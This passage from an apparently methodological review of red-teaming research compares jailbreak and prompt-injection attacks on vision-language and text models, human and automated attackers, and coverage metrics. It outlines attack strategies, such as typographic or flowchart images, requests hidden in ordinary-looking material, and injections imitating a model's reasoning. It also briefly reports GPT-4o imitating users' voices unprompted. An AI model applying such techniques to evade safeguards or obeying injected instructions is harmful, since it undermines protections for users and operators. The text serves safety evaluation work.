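Cui and colleagues trained MAMJ's attacker against GPT-4o alone, then used it unchanged on Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (2025) and Seed 2.0 (2026). Its ASR on both was within three points of its 82.0% on GPT-4o. They did not train an attacker against either new victim or test the untrained attacker on them, so the share of the training gain that transferred is unknown. IDEATOR with the same underlying attacker model is a rough substitute for the untrained attacker. MAMJ led it by 20 points on GPT-4o, 23 on Gemini and 20 on Seed, so by this measure the benefit of training did not shrink on the new victims.

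The paper also argues for transfer on the grounds that MAMJ's results vary less across victims than those of untrained attackers. MAMJ's range is 3.8 points and IDEATOR's is 6.3. But rates near 80% have less room to vary than rates near 60%, and on the logit scale, which corrects for this, the ranges are almost identical (0.25 and 0.26). IDEATOR also attacks each victim from scratch, so its variation reflects differences in how hard the victims are to attack, not transfer.

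Transfer also means something slightly different for the two systems, because MAMJ can revise its attack after a new victim model's first reply, whereas MM-Plan relies entirely on its earlier training.

### From attacks to a benchmark

Because IDEATOR's pairs transferred well, the researchers turned a larger collection of them into a fixed test set called VLJailbreakBench. It covers 12 safety topics divided into 46 subcategories. Gemini wrote 20 harmful queries for each subcategory, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 removed the harmless ones, which left 916 of the 920.

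The researchers then generated two sets of attacks. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5 with up to ten attempts per query, and they kept one successful pair per query. For the challenge set, Gemini 1.5 Pro attacked GPT-4o Mini with up to nine attempts per query, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking later took over as the attacker. They kept three successful pairs per query, choosing at random if there were more.

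The benchmark has 3,654 pairs, ten fewer than the 3,664 expected from four pairs for each of 916 queries. The published percentages for the 12 topics imply that the challenge set contains 2,738 pairs, ten short of the expected three per query (2,748), while the base set has all 916. Presumably the attacker found fewer than three successes for a few queries.

The main results are for the challenge set. They use versions of the commercial models that were current in February 2025, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge.

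| Victim | ASR | Part in building or scoring the set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 72.21% | victim used to select the pairs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71.44% | attacker and judge |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.40% | none |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.70% | none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.84% | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.94% | attacker |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 55.25% | none |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 50.22% | none |
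| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 47.95% | none |
| GPT-4o | 46.31% | screened the queries |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.65% | none |

These rates are percentages of pairs, whereas an ordinary ASR is a percentage of goals. Of the 2,738 pairs, 538 worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on how those 538 are spread across the queries, between 20% and 59% of the queries had at least one pair that worked.

### The effect of keeping only successes

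GPT-4o Mini comes first partly because the researchers built the challenge set only from pairs that had already worked on it once. The paper acknowledges that the model's high score is "somewhat expected" for this reason.

The size of the effect depends on how consistently each pair works. Suppose a pair succeeds on the source model with probability $p$ and on another model with probability $q$. If the researchers try each pair once and keep only the successes, the expected ASR of the pairs they keep is

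$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} \ \text{on the source model} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[pq]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} \ \text{on the other model}.$$

For example, if half the pairs work 20% of the time and half work 80% of the time, the average success rate is 50% before selection, but the selected pairs will work 68% of the time on the same model. If $q$ is independent of $p$, selection leaves the other model's ASR unchanged. If the two models tend to be vulnerable to the same pairs, selection raises the other model's ASR too. Selection can therefore inflate the scores of both the source and models that resemble it, such as GPT-4o.

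The same arithmetic helps explain why GPT-4o Mini's score isn't 100%. About 28% of the pairs failed when the researchers sent them to the model again. Some had probably succeeded by luck the first time, though a change of judge or an update to the model could also have contributed.

GPT-4o Mini leads the next two models by less than one point, so it would probably have ranked lower without selection. Publishing the failed attempts along with the successes would let other researchers estimate how much lower.

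### What a frozen set can rank

A frozen set of attacks works best for comparing models that weren't used to build it. Each model receives the same inputs and the same judge scores the responses, so the gap between Qwen2-VL-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is good evidence that Claude resisted these attacks better, though it may not resist other attacks better. PHANTOM, a frozen set of 47,524 attacks from five strategies, shows how much the results depend on the choice of strategy. The last column of the table is a simple average of the other five columns.

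| Victim (2026) | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC-Attack | CS-DJ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9% | 30.5% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 78.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7% | 26.1% | 14.6% | 67.5% | 78.5% | 45.1% |
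| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% | 47.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most vulnerable of the six models to IDEATOR's pairs and the least vulnerable to FC-Attack, which presents a request as a flowchart. The three Claude models have nearly the same average but very different weaknesses. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MML's attack success rate fell from 56.2% to 2.8%, while IDEATOR's rose from 8.8% to 32.6%. Two testers who each used only one of these attacks would reach opposite conclusions about whether the newer model was safer.

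The exact figures call for some caution. One automated classifier judged every reply, and Gallivanone and colleagues counted empty replies as refusals. They received more empty replies from the Claude models and attribute them mostly to content filters, so the table describes the whole commercial service, including its filters. They also say that every model received the same 1,100 attacks per strategy, but the MML percentages imply otherwise. GPT-5.4's rate in the first category, 71.76%, is impossible with the planned 80 attacks and fits 61 successes out of 85. This discrepancy is too small to explain a fall of more than 50 points.

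### How test sets age

A frozen set also finds fewer failures as developers improve their defences. In 2023, the strongest images in MM-SafetyBench had an average ASR of 72% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. When Cui and colleagues ran the benchmark's ready-made attacks in 2026, the rates were 10.1% on GPT-4o, 9.5% on Seed 2.0 and 3.7% on Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. MAMJ succeeded on about 80% of the same 1,680 questions against the same three models. The models could therefore still give harmful answers to those questions, even though the old images rarely worked.

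Older attack sets also stop distinguishing between newer models. In *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (2026), attacks from four of six existing benchmarks had a 0% success rate against Qwen3-VL-Plus, and the other two reached at most 1.64%. Attacks from MemJack, the paper's own system, had a 61.78% success rate against the same model but only 0.25% against GPT-5-Mini, so even a new set can be nearly useless against some models.

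Publishing a set of attacks can make it lose difficulty faster, because developers can train on the attacks. In the fine-tuning test with ARMs, such training stopped one fixed attack completely, but some newly generated attacks still worked. Rerunning the generator against current models restores some of the set's difficulty but changes the attacks, so scores from the old and new versions are not comparable.

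## How automated and human red teamers compare

A fixed set of attacks becomes less challenging over time, so developers need a steady supply of new ones, written by people or programs. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) argue that programs are better at producing them. In their study of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking text models, users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%.

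### People with scripts and people without

In many Crucible challenges, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret it was instructed to protect. The site has a chat window for manual attacks and a programming interface, with sample code, for automated ones. Over the 400 days to March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Only 2% of the attempts worked, so Mulla and colleagues instead measured success by user-challenge pair, counting a pair as successful if the user ever solved the challenge.

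| How the user worked | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual sessions only | 6,280 | 47.6% |

The study counts an attempt as automated if a person used a program to send it, whether or not a model wrote it. It therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, rather than comparing humans to an attacker model.

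Users also chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved anything. Casual visitors like these mostly count as manual users, which lowers the manual success rate.

The results for individual challenges suggest that picking easier challenges explains little of automated users' higher success rate. If manual users had tried the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly their actual rate. Automated users also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although many of those comparisons include fewer than ten automated users.

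The way the researchers identified automation is a more serious problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, whose strongest sign of automation was the number of requests, and had two language models review the sessions it flagged. A user who gave up after three tries would therefore start out as a manual failure, while one who kept going for days was more likely to count as automated. Persistence, which helps people solve challenges, also helps define the automated group.

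A pair counts as automated if any of its sessions were automated, even if the user found the solution by hand. Nearly half of the successes credited to automation (118 of 241) come from pairs that used both automated and manual methods.

It is hard to say how many more attempts the automated users made. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But they count 868 automated sessions, which at that average would make about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains. The published ratio therefore can't be right, although automated sessions were surely longer.

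When manual users did succeed, they were often faster, with a median time to a solution of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated users. The ratio of these medians is nearly eight, although the abstract gives 5.2. Mulla and colleagues point out that the comparison is biased, because someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script for it.

The researchers all work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and also works in automated red teaming. They acknowledge several of these problems, and recommend that people come up with the ideas and that programs test variations on them. The data fit that advice reasonably well, but they don't show that giving an average manual user a script would raise their success rate by 22 points.

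### One search against hundreds of people

A fairer test would have people and a program attack the same targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attempts this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. The comparison covers 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a text-based model and usually a defence. The human attacks came from a contest, and the automated ones came from a search that used up to 800 queries per scenario.

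| Attacker | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|
| All contest participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The human group broke every scenario, but a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded. Usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, whereas the search had a single run. If only 1% of people could break a particular scenario and 300 tried it independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. The group result is therefore weak evidence of how a typical person compares with the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

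Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best beat the search by about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search. They could also spend more effort on some scenarios than others.

Nasr and colleagues give two general reasons why comparing human and automated red teamers is difficult. Contest participants range from experts to beginners, and some submit many careless attempts, so average results understate what a skilled professional could do. The time each attempt takes also varies widely. A program may need many more attempts than a person and still finish sooner, so counting queries can understate its efficiency.

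By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model that outperformed people in a copy of a public prompt injection contest. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against a group of defending models, which learned to resist it at the same time. In the contest scenarios, which were not part of its training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 84% of the time, while people succeeded 13% of the time.

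The human data in this comparison come from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios, an average of roughly 500 for each combination of model and scenario, though the effort was uneven. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the site hid the names. In nearly all scenarios, they also had to keep the model's final reply from revealing that anything had gone wrong. Successful attacks accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so there were still more to find when the contest ended.

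GPT-Red had advantages that the participants lacked. OpenAI built it specifically to attack models of this kind and trained it with as much computation as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red made per scenario or what they cost. The 71-point gap is much too large to dismiss, but it is between a specialised attacker and a crowd of people who split their attention among 13 targets.

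The two results also concern different generations of attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search used Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers generally succeed more often, and training can raise success rates far more, as it did for MM-Plan. A finding that human red teamers outperform automated ones can therefore go out of date within months.

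Neither result covers the attacks that multimodal red teamers specialise in. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), acknowledges that the model has had less training on multimodal attacks, multi-turn attacks and getting models to produce prohibited content, all of which can be part of a single VLM jailbreak.

### Libraries made by people and by machines

Human and automated red teamers can also be compared by the attacks they invent. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. One reads recent research on jailbreaks, proposes attacks and writes the code for them. The other picks attacks from the resulting library, combines them and records which combinations work. The system attacks only text models.

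Zhou and colleagues tried three versions of the library on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Attack library | ASR |
|---|---|
| Human-made attacks only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed attacks only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but two of its tables give 82%, which is more likely to be correct. With 240 requests, the three-point difference between the first two versions is about seven requests, and its standard error is about 3.9 points if the results came from separate samples. The two libraries therefore did about equally well. The full library's seven-point advantage over the human-made one is more likely to be real, though it is still less than twice its standard error.

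The labels are also misleading. One of the four "human-made" attacks is PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts. Some of the eight "machine-proposed" attacks are new, but others are techniques that researchers had already published and the agent only implemented. The machine-proposed library was also twice as large. The experiment usefully shows that an agent can turn research papers into working attacks about as effective as the starting set, but it doesn't separate human ideas from machine ideas.

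In some studies, "human red teaming" can mean a fixed set of existing prompts. *AutoRed* (2025) uses four fixed datasets as its human baseline. Zhou and colleagues compare AutoRedTeamer with AIR-Bench, a set of human-curated prompts covering 314 categories of risk. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AIR-Bench had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21%, compared with 90% for AutoRedTeamer. But AutoRedTeamer could revise or replace its prompts after a refusal, while the AIR-Bench prompts stayed the same. A person who could read the victim model's replies would also revise their prompts. The comparison is therefore between fixed and adaptive attacks, and would probably favour the adaptive ones regardless of who wrote the prompts.

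### Strategies that people found first

People discovered many of the strategies that automated systems now use. Researchers designed FigStep's typographic images and MML's transformed ones by hand. AutoRedTeamer's starting library includes jailbreaks written by people, one of them by a well-known expert. Even the distraction strategy that TreeTeaming discovered improved on an idea researchers had already published.

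Outside experts have also found failures that developers had missed. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), red teamers found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like prohibited ones, got around the company's safeguards on image generators. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature also found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated attacker that optimises its success rate on a fixed list of requests would have no reason to look for voice imitation, because it was not on the list.

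However, automated red teamers sometimes find new attacks before humans do. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning. The attack's success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but, after further training, fell below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The historical record is weak evidence about ability, because people had a head start of several years and attacker models learn from what people published. A better test would check whether an attacker model can find a known strategy unaided when its training data predate that strategy. If it could, the human discovery would reflect that head start more than any special talent.

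### Tests with images

People have red-teamed VLMs for as long as these models have existed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) lists visual jailbreaks among the subjects of human contests on the Arena, a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. But tests of the multimodal loops described in earlier sections compared them mainly with other automated methods and with fixed attacks, as in the tests of TreeTeaming by Li and colleagues.

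In an early attack on GPT-4V by Wu and colleagues, human edits to machine-generated prompts raised the success rate from 59% to 99%. This suggests how much people can add by editing, but it doesn't show how well human red teamers would do starting from scratch.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison with images. It tested a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into a picture of the same text before a VLM reads it. VLMs were less likely to obey instructions in a picture than the same instructions in plain text. This may seem to conflict with FigStep, which used rendered text to get around refusals, but the researchers argue that refusing a harmful request and obeying an instruction are separate behaviours that can both be weaker when the input is an image.

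Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see each model's replies and actions, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. Two automated attackers attempted some of the same banking tasks. One used reinforcement learning to write a short ending for a fixed template. The other had a language model write whole templates and revise them based on the target model's replies.

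Zhang and colleagues report one set of results for the human attacks and another for all attacks combined. They say the combined results cover 45 pairs of a task and an attacker's goal, but for the four victims that people attacked, the percentages fit only the 42 pairs in the human test. For example, 13 out of 42 is 31.0%, but no whole number out of 45 gives that rate. The two sets of results therefore seem to cover the same pairs and can be compared directly. The table shows both as the number of pairs with at least one successful attack.

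| Victim | Plain text: people | Plain text: all attackers | Rendered text: people | Rendered text: all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

On GPT-5.4 mini, the automated attackers succeeded on 15 pairs that the experts had missed with plain text, and on four with rendered text. On Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded on one pair that the experts had missed. They found no new pairs on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence of their ability, because the researchers only reused attacks developed on other models and never optimised any against these two.

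The table doesn't show how many pairs the people added, because there are no separate results for the automated attackers on these 42 pairs. With rendered text, the language-model attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini on 21.3% of a set of 75 banking and office tasks, almost the same as the experts' 21.4% on the 42 banking tasks. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks differ.

This experiment also tests only part of what a multimodal red teamer does. The experts wrote text, and a program turned it into black letters on a white background. They couldn't draw a diagram, choose a photograph or combine pictures, the tasks where a person's visual judgment might help most. The attacks aimed to trigger unauthorised actions, such as sending money, rather than obtain harmful information. The results therefore can't show whether a skilled person with an image editor would beat a loop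 such as IDEATOR or ARMs.

### The people inside automated systems

Comparisons between people and programs tend to overlook the work that people do to make the programs run. The systems described in this and earlier sections depend on several kinds of human work:

| Work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Defining harm | The creators of VE-Safety chose 15 categories from company policies. |
| Supplying a starting point | TRUST-VLM uses eight worked examples per category. AutoRedTeamer begins with four attacks. |
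| Designing tools | The ARMs team designed 11 of the agent's 17 attacks. |
| Choosing images | Researchers collected VE-Safety's schematics, floor plans and other pictures by hand. |
| Checking results | *IDEATOR*'s researchers read the replies themselves. Nine people reviewed each conversation in MM-Plan's audit. |

Some of this work happens only once, so the effort per attack falls as a developer runs the system more often. But people have to repeat judge checks for each new victim or attack. GPT-Red also needed a large collection of simulated environments, each with rules for what the attacker could control and what counted as a success.

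The choice of which harms to test has the greatest influence on the result. An automated loop can make thousands of attempts at a goal, but someone first has to decide that the goal is worth testing. Even AutoRedTeamer, which generates its own test cases from the name of a risk, uses 314 risks from an existing taxonomy. If a harm is missing from the list, a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the other harms won't reveal the omission.

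### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* divides red teaming into manual, automated and mixed methods, and says the company uses all three. OpenAI now relies more on automation, using its GPT-Red model to generate attacks for training its other models. It says human exercises take a long time to design and can't produce enough varied attacks for this purpose. It still plans to combine GPT-Red with human and outside testing.

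Other developers rely partly on public contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, describes Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest as a recurring event, held six times between late 2025 and August 2026. New rounds bring new scenarios and newer models, so the contest becomes outdated less quickly than a fixed test set. Gray Swan supplies both human and automated testing, as it also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which Dziemian and colleagues say is used in evaluations of frontier models.

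Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the contest used in OpenAI's comparison. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Participants tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions in simulated environments, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week. The rules required a human to direct each agent under test, and barred anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

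The contest also shows why human testing is becoming harder to organise. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because a participant may have to set up a realistic environment and plant text or images where the agent will find them. Fredrikson said that fewer people are able and willing to do this, although the platform's community has stayed at about 15,000. Gray Swan has started offering beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more of them.

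Fredrikson's company sells red teaming, so he has an interest in saying skilled testers are scarce. But his account fits OpenAI's complaint that human testing doesn't scale. If both are right, developers may automate more of their testing because they can't hire enough people, even without good evidence that automation finds the same failures.

### How to run a fair test

A direct comparison between people and a multimodal loop would be fairly simple to design, and it should hold four things constant.

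For a fair comparison, human and automated red teamers should attack the same version of the same VLM, with the same system prompt and content filters. They should also have the same access, so if one can continue a conversation after a refusal, the other can too. The humans should have an image generator and editor at least as good as the automated system's.

The organisers should also give both sides the same goals, drawn at random from a larger set and kept out of the loop's training. Neither side should be able to skip difficult goals the way Crucible's users and most contest participants could. Some goals should require reasoning about an image the organisers supply, because a test of only requests that work as text could end up measuring skill with words.

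Both sides also need the same judge, who shouldn't know whether a person or a program made each attack. Since more attempts create more chances for false successes, people should check every recorded success and a sample of failures. The organisers should repeat each successful attack a few times to measure how reliably it works.

Cost is the hardest to equalise. For each side it can be written as

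$$c = F + wh + qn,$$

where $F$ is the cost of preparing the attacker, $w$ is the hourly wage, $h$ is the number of hours, $q$ is the average cost of an attempt, including computation, and $n$ is the number of attempts. For people, wages account for most of the cost. For a trained attacker, $F$ may be the largest part, and the result will depend on how many future tests share it.

Comparing human and automated red teamers at equal cost would be a very different test from comparing them over an equal number of attempts. The seven experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues submitted 2,894 strategies for about $20,000, or roughly $7 per strategy. MM-Plan's training queries to GPT-5 cost about one cent per plan. At that rate, $20,000 would pay for the queries for about two million plans, although computation and engineers' time would reduce that number. An equal-cost comparison is useful to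 a developer with a fixed budget. Comparing equal numbers of attempts would be more useful for predicting the success of an outsider whose account might be suspended after a few hundred suspicious requests.

The organisers could plot the share of goals with a confirmed success against money spent and, separately, against attempts. They should show results for individual people and runs of the loop, as well as pooled results for equal numbers of people and runs. This would avoid comparing hundreds of people with one run, as in the group result from Nasr and colleagues.

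The test would also need nearly 390 goals per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance threshold, if each side attacked different goals. About 230 shared goals would be enough if the two sides' results differed on 30% of them. Some of the comparisons above used far fewer, such as 29 scenarios or 42 pairs.

The comparison should include a third group of people who work with the automated loop, choosing its strategies and correcting its images. On Crucible, users who mixed manual and automated sessions succeeded less often than those who only automated (63.1% against 76.9%). Human involvement might explain the gap, but the mixed group would also contain more of the difficult cases if some users turned to scripts only after failing by hand. Assigning people to the three groups at random would remove that bias.

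## How much of the space of failures gets covered

A test like that would show whether people or programs succeeded on more goals, but not how many kinds of failure each had found. An attacker with one very good trick can get harmful answers to nearly every request on a list. A developer who then blocks that trick still knows little about the model's other weaknesses.

Coverage is the share of a stated set of harms, strategies or interaction types in which a method finds at least one failure.

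### Choosing the denominator

For $k$ categories of harm, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write coverage as

$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\Big[\max_{p \in A} V_j(p) > \tau_j\Big].$$

Here $A$ is the set of prompts that the attacker has found, $V_j(p)$ is a detector's score for how badly the reply to prompt $p$ fails in category $j$, and $\tau_j$ is the score above which a reply counts as a failure. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for strategies and interaction types.

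Measured coverage depends on how finely the list of attacks is divided. ARMs, for example, has a library of 17 attacks, which Chen and colleagues group into five patterns. Six of them share the pattern of hiding the request in ordinary-looking material, such as an email thread or a news report.

| Attacks that succeed | Share of the 17 attacks | Share of the five patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All six from one pattern | 35% | 20% |
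| One from each pattern | 29% | 100% |

Attacks can also be sorted into six interaction types, according to whether the victim model's context includes earlier turns and whether the request has no image, an image that only carries or illustrates it, or an image that it depends on. This is cleaner than sorting them into single-turn, multi-turn and image-based attacks, because those categories overlap. Many of MM-Plan's attacks, for example, are both multi-turn and image-based. IDEATOR's 94% success rate on MiniGPT-4 comes mainly from one of the six types, because each attempt starts a new conversation and the images are generated from written descriptions.

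Covering everything on a list also doesn't show what the list leaves out. Before Zhang and colleagues described Visual Exclusivity, a tester could have covered every strategy on a typical list without trying any attack of that kind.

### Why success rates and coverage differ

Suppose a tester has 100 goals and recognises ten families of strategy. An attacker that succeeds on 90 goals, always with the same family, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% and covers 10% of the families. An attacker that succeeds on 40 goals but uses eight families has an ASR of 40% and covers 80% of the families.

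Real tests show similar gaps in coverage. When Wei and colleagues' system, which attacks text models, had to search all six of its categories, it found 47 failures spread across them. Without that requirement, it found 44 failures in only two categories. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a system that attacks AI agents. The version that worked only on attacks it already considered promising had a higher attack success rate than the version that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities instead of 81.

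Coverage has its own weakness, because a single success is enough to cover a category. On the easier base set of *IDEATOR*'s benchmark, which has 916 pairs in 12 topics, ten attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ASR of 1.09%. Those ten successes fell in nine topics, so coverage was 75% even though the model resisted almost every attack. The other ten models had successes in all 12 topics, so coverage by topic couldn't distinguish them, although their ASRs ranged from 8% to 53%.

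Judge errors can also distort coverage more than ASR. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, it would record about nine successes on these 916 pairs even if the model never failed. Such errors would barely change a high ASR, but they could account for nearly all of the 75% coverage. Any category with only one or two successes should therefore be checked by hand.

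Coverage can also be low either because the attacker never tried most strategies or because it tried them all and the victim resisted. ASPIRE distinguishes these cases by sorting combinations of harm, method and entry point into confirmed, partial, failed and untested. A tester of VLMs could do the same, and could also separate failed attacks in which the victim refused from those in which it misread the picture.

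### Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes

An attacker with 800 successes has many more chances to use a rare strategy than one with 100. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) addresses this problem for prompt injection against text-based agents. Its attacker writes an attack for each of 132 sub-techniques, grouped under 34 techniques, and revises the attacks that fail. Coverage is the share of the 34 techniques that appear in at least one successful attack.

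On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AUTOPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, while PIMiner, the best of three competing attackers on this measure, succeeded with 22. Another competitor succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI but with only 21 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis then drew a random sample of the same number of successes from each attacker and counted the techniques in each.

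| Successes per attacker | Techniques, AUTOPI | Techniques, PIMiner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 22 |
| 98 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 14.3 |

When AUTOPI and PIMiner are compared at 98 successes each, AUTOPI's lead shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. At eight successes each, PIMiner leads. PIMiner's attacks are longer and usually combine several techniques, so a few of them cover many techniques, but later successes mostly repeat the same combinations. Comparing equal numbers of successes is therefore fairer than comparing raw totals, but the ranking still depends on the number chosen.

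The coverage measurement also risks being circular, because AUTOPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure its coverage. An attack could count as a new technique just because the generator was told to use that technique. To avoid this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful attack three times from its text alone, without being told which attacker wrote it. A label generally needed two of the three votes to count. Only 73% of the successes from AUTOPI's sweep through the taxonomy contained the sub-technique the generator had been told to use, so labels based on its instructions would have been unreliable.

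The other check ignores the taxonomy and measures how far apart the attacks' embeddings are. In samples of 98, AUTOPI and PIMiner scored about the same with one embedding model, and PIMiner scored higher with another. AUTOPI led with both models only on scenarios that a simple fixed attack could not break. Its attacks do seem varied, but some of its lead in coverage probably comes from using the taxonomy as the measure.

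### How evenly the successes are spread

Coverage treats a family with one success the same as a family with 80. He and colleagues therefore also report the Gini-Simpson index. If a share $p_i$ of the successes belongs to family $i$, the index is

$$D = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of families. This is the chance that two successes, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different families. He and colleagues pair it with normalised Shannon entropy,

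$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln K},$$

which runs from 0 when all the successes belong to one family to 1 when they are spread evenly over all $K$.

The table applies both measures to made-up attackers, with ten families in the taxonomy:

| Successes | Coverage | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in one family | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 in each of two families | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
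| 33 in one family, 1 in each of seven others | 80% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 5 in each of eight families | 80% | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In the two middle rows, the Gini-Simpson index is higher for the attacker with two families than for the one with eight, because squaring the shares gives rare families very little weight. Entropy gives them more weight and is slightly higher for the attacker with eight. That attacker's seven single successes may be the most valuable results in the table for a developer who wants to know which weaknesses exist, but its 33 attacks of the same kind are a drawback for one who wants varied training data.

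Neither measure shows how many successes there were. Eight successes, one in each of eight families, would give the same values as 40 spread evenly over the same families. Reports that use either measure should therefore also include the coverage figure and the number of successes.

### Distances between prompts and between pictures

Measures based on distance don't need a taxonomy. In their tests of TreeTeaming, Li and colleagues define text diversity as one minus the average Self-BLEU score. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and Self-BLEU compares each prompt with the others in the same set. For images, they use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors, and define diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the pictures' vectors.

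| Method | Text diversity | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0 | 0.075 |
| MML | 0 | 0.078 |
| SI-Attack | 0.17 | 0.447 |
| TRUST-VLM | 0.88 | 0.500 |
| TreeTeaming | 0.83 | 0.641 |

TreeTeaming has the most varied pictures, but TRUST-VLM has slightly more varied text, even though it uses one template and TreeTeaming uses up to 15 strategies. The comparison is rough because TRUST-VLM's code wasn't public and its figures presumably come from its own paper. Self-BLEU also can't distinguish a new strategy from a reworded old one, so rewording a prompt raises the diversity score even if the victim model fails for the same reason.

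Image distance has a similar limitation. SI-Attack gets a fairly high score even though its only strategy is shuffling the parts of an image. FigStep and MML get low scores because their pictures all show text, and CLIP represents pictures of text similarly. Low scores are correct for these two attacks, since each uses a single strategy, but a system that used rendered text in several different ways would also score low.

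The goals also add variety, so 500 different questions in one template will look more diverse than one question repeated 500 times. Damianakis and Psounis reduce this effect by replacing the goal, and any names or numbers in it, with placeholders before computing an embedding.

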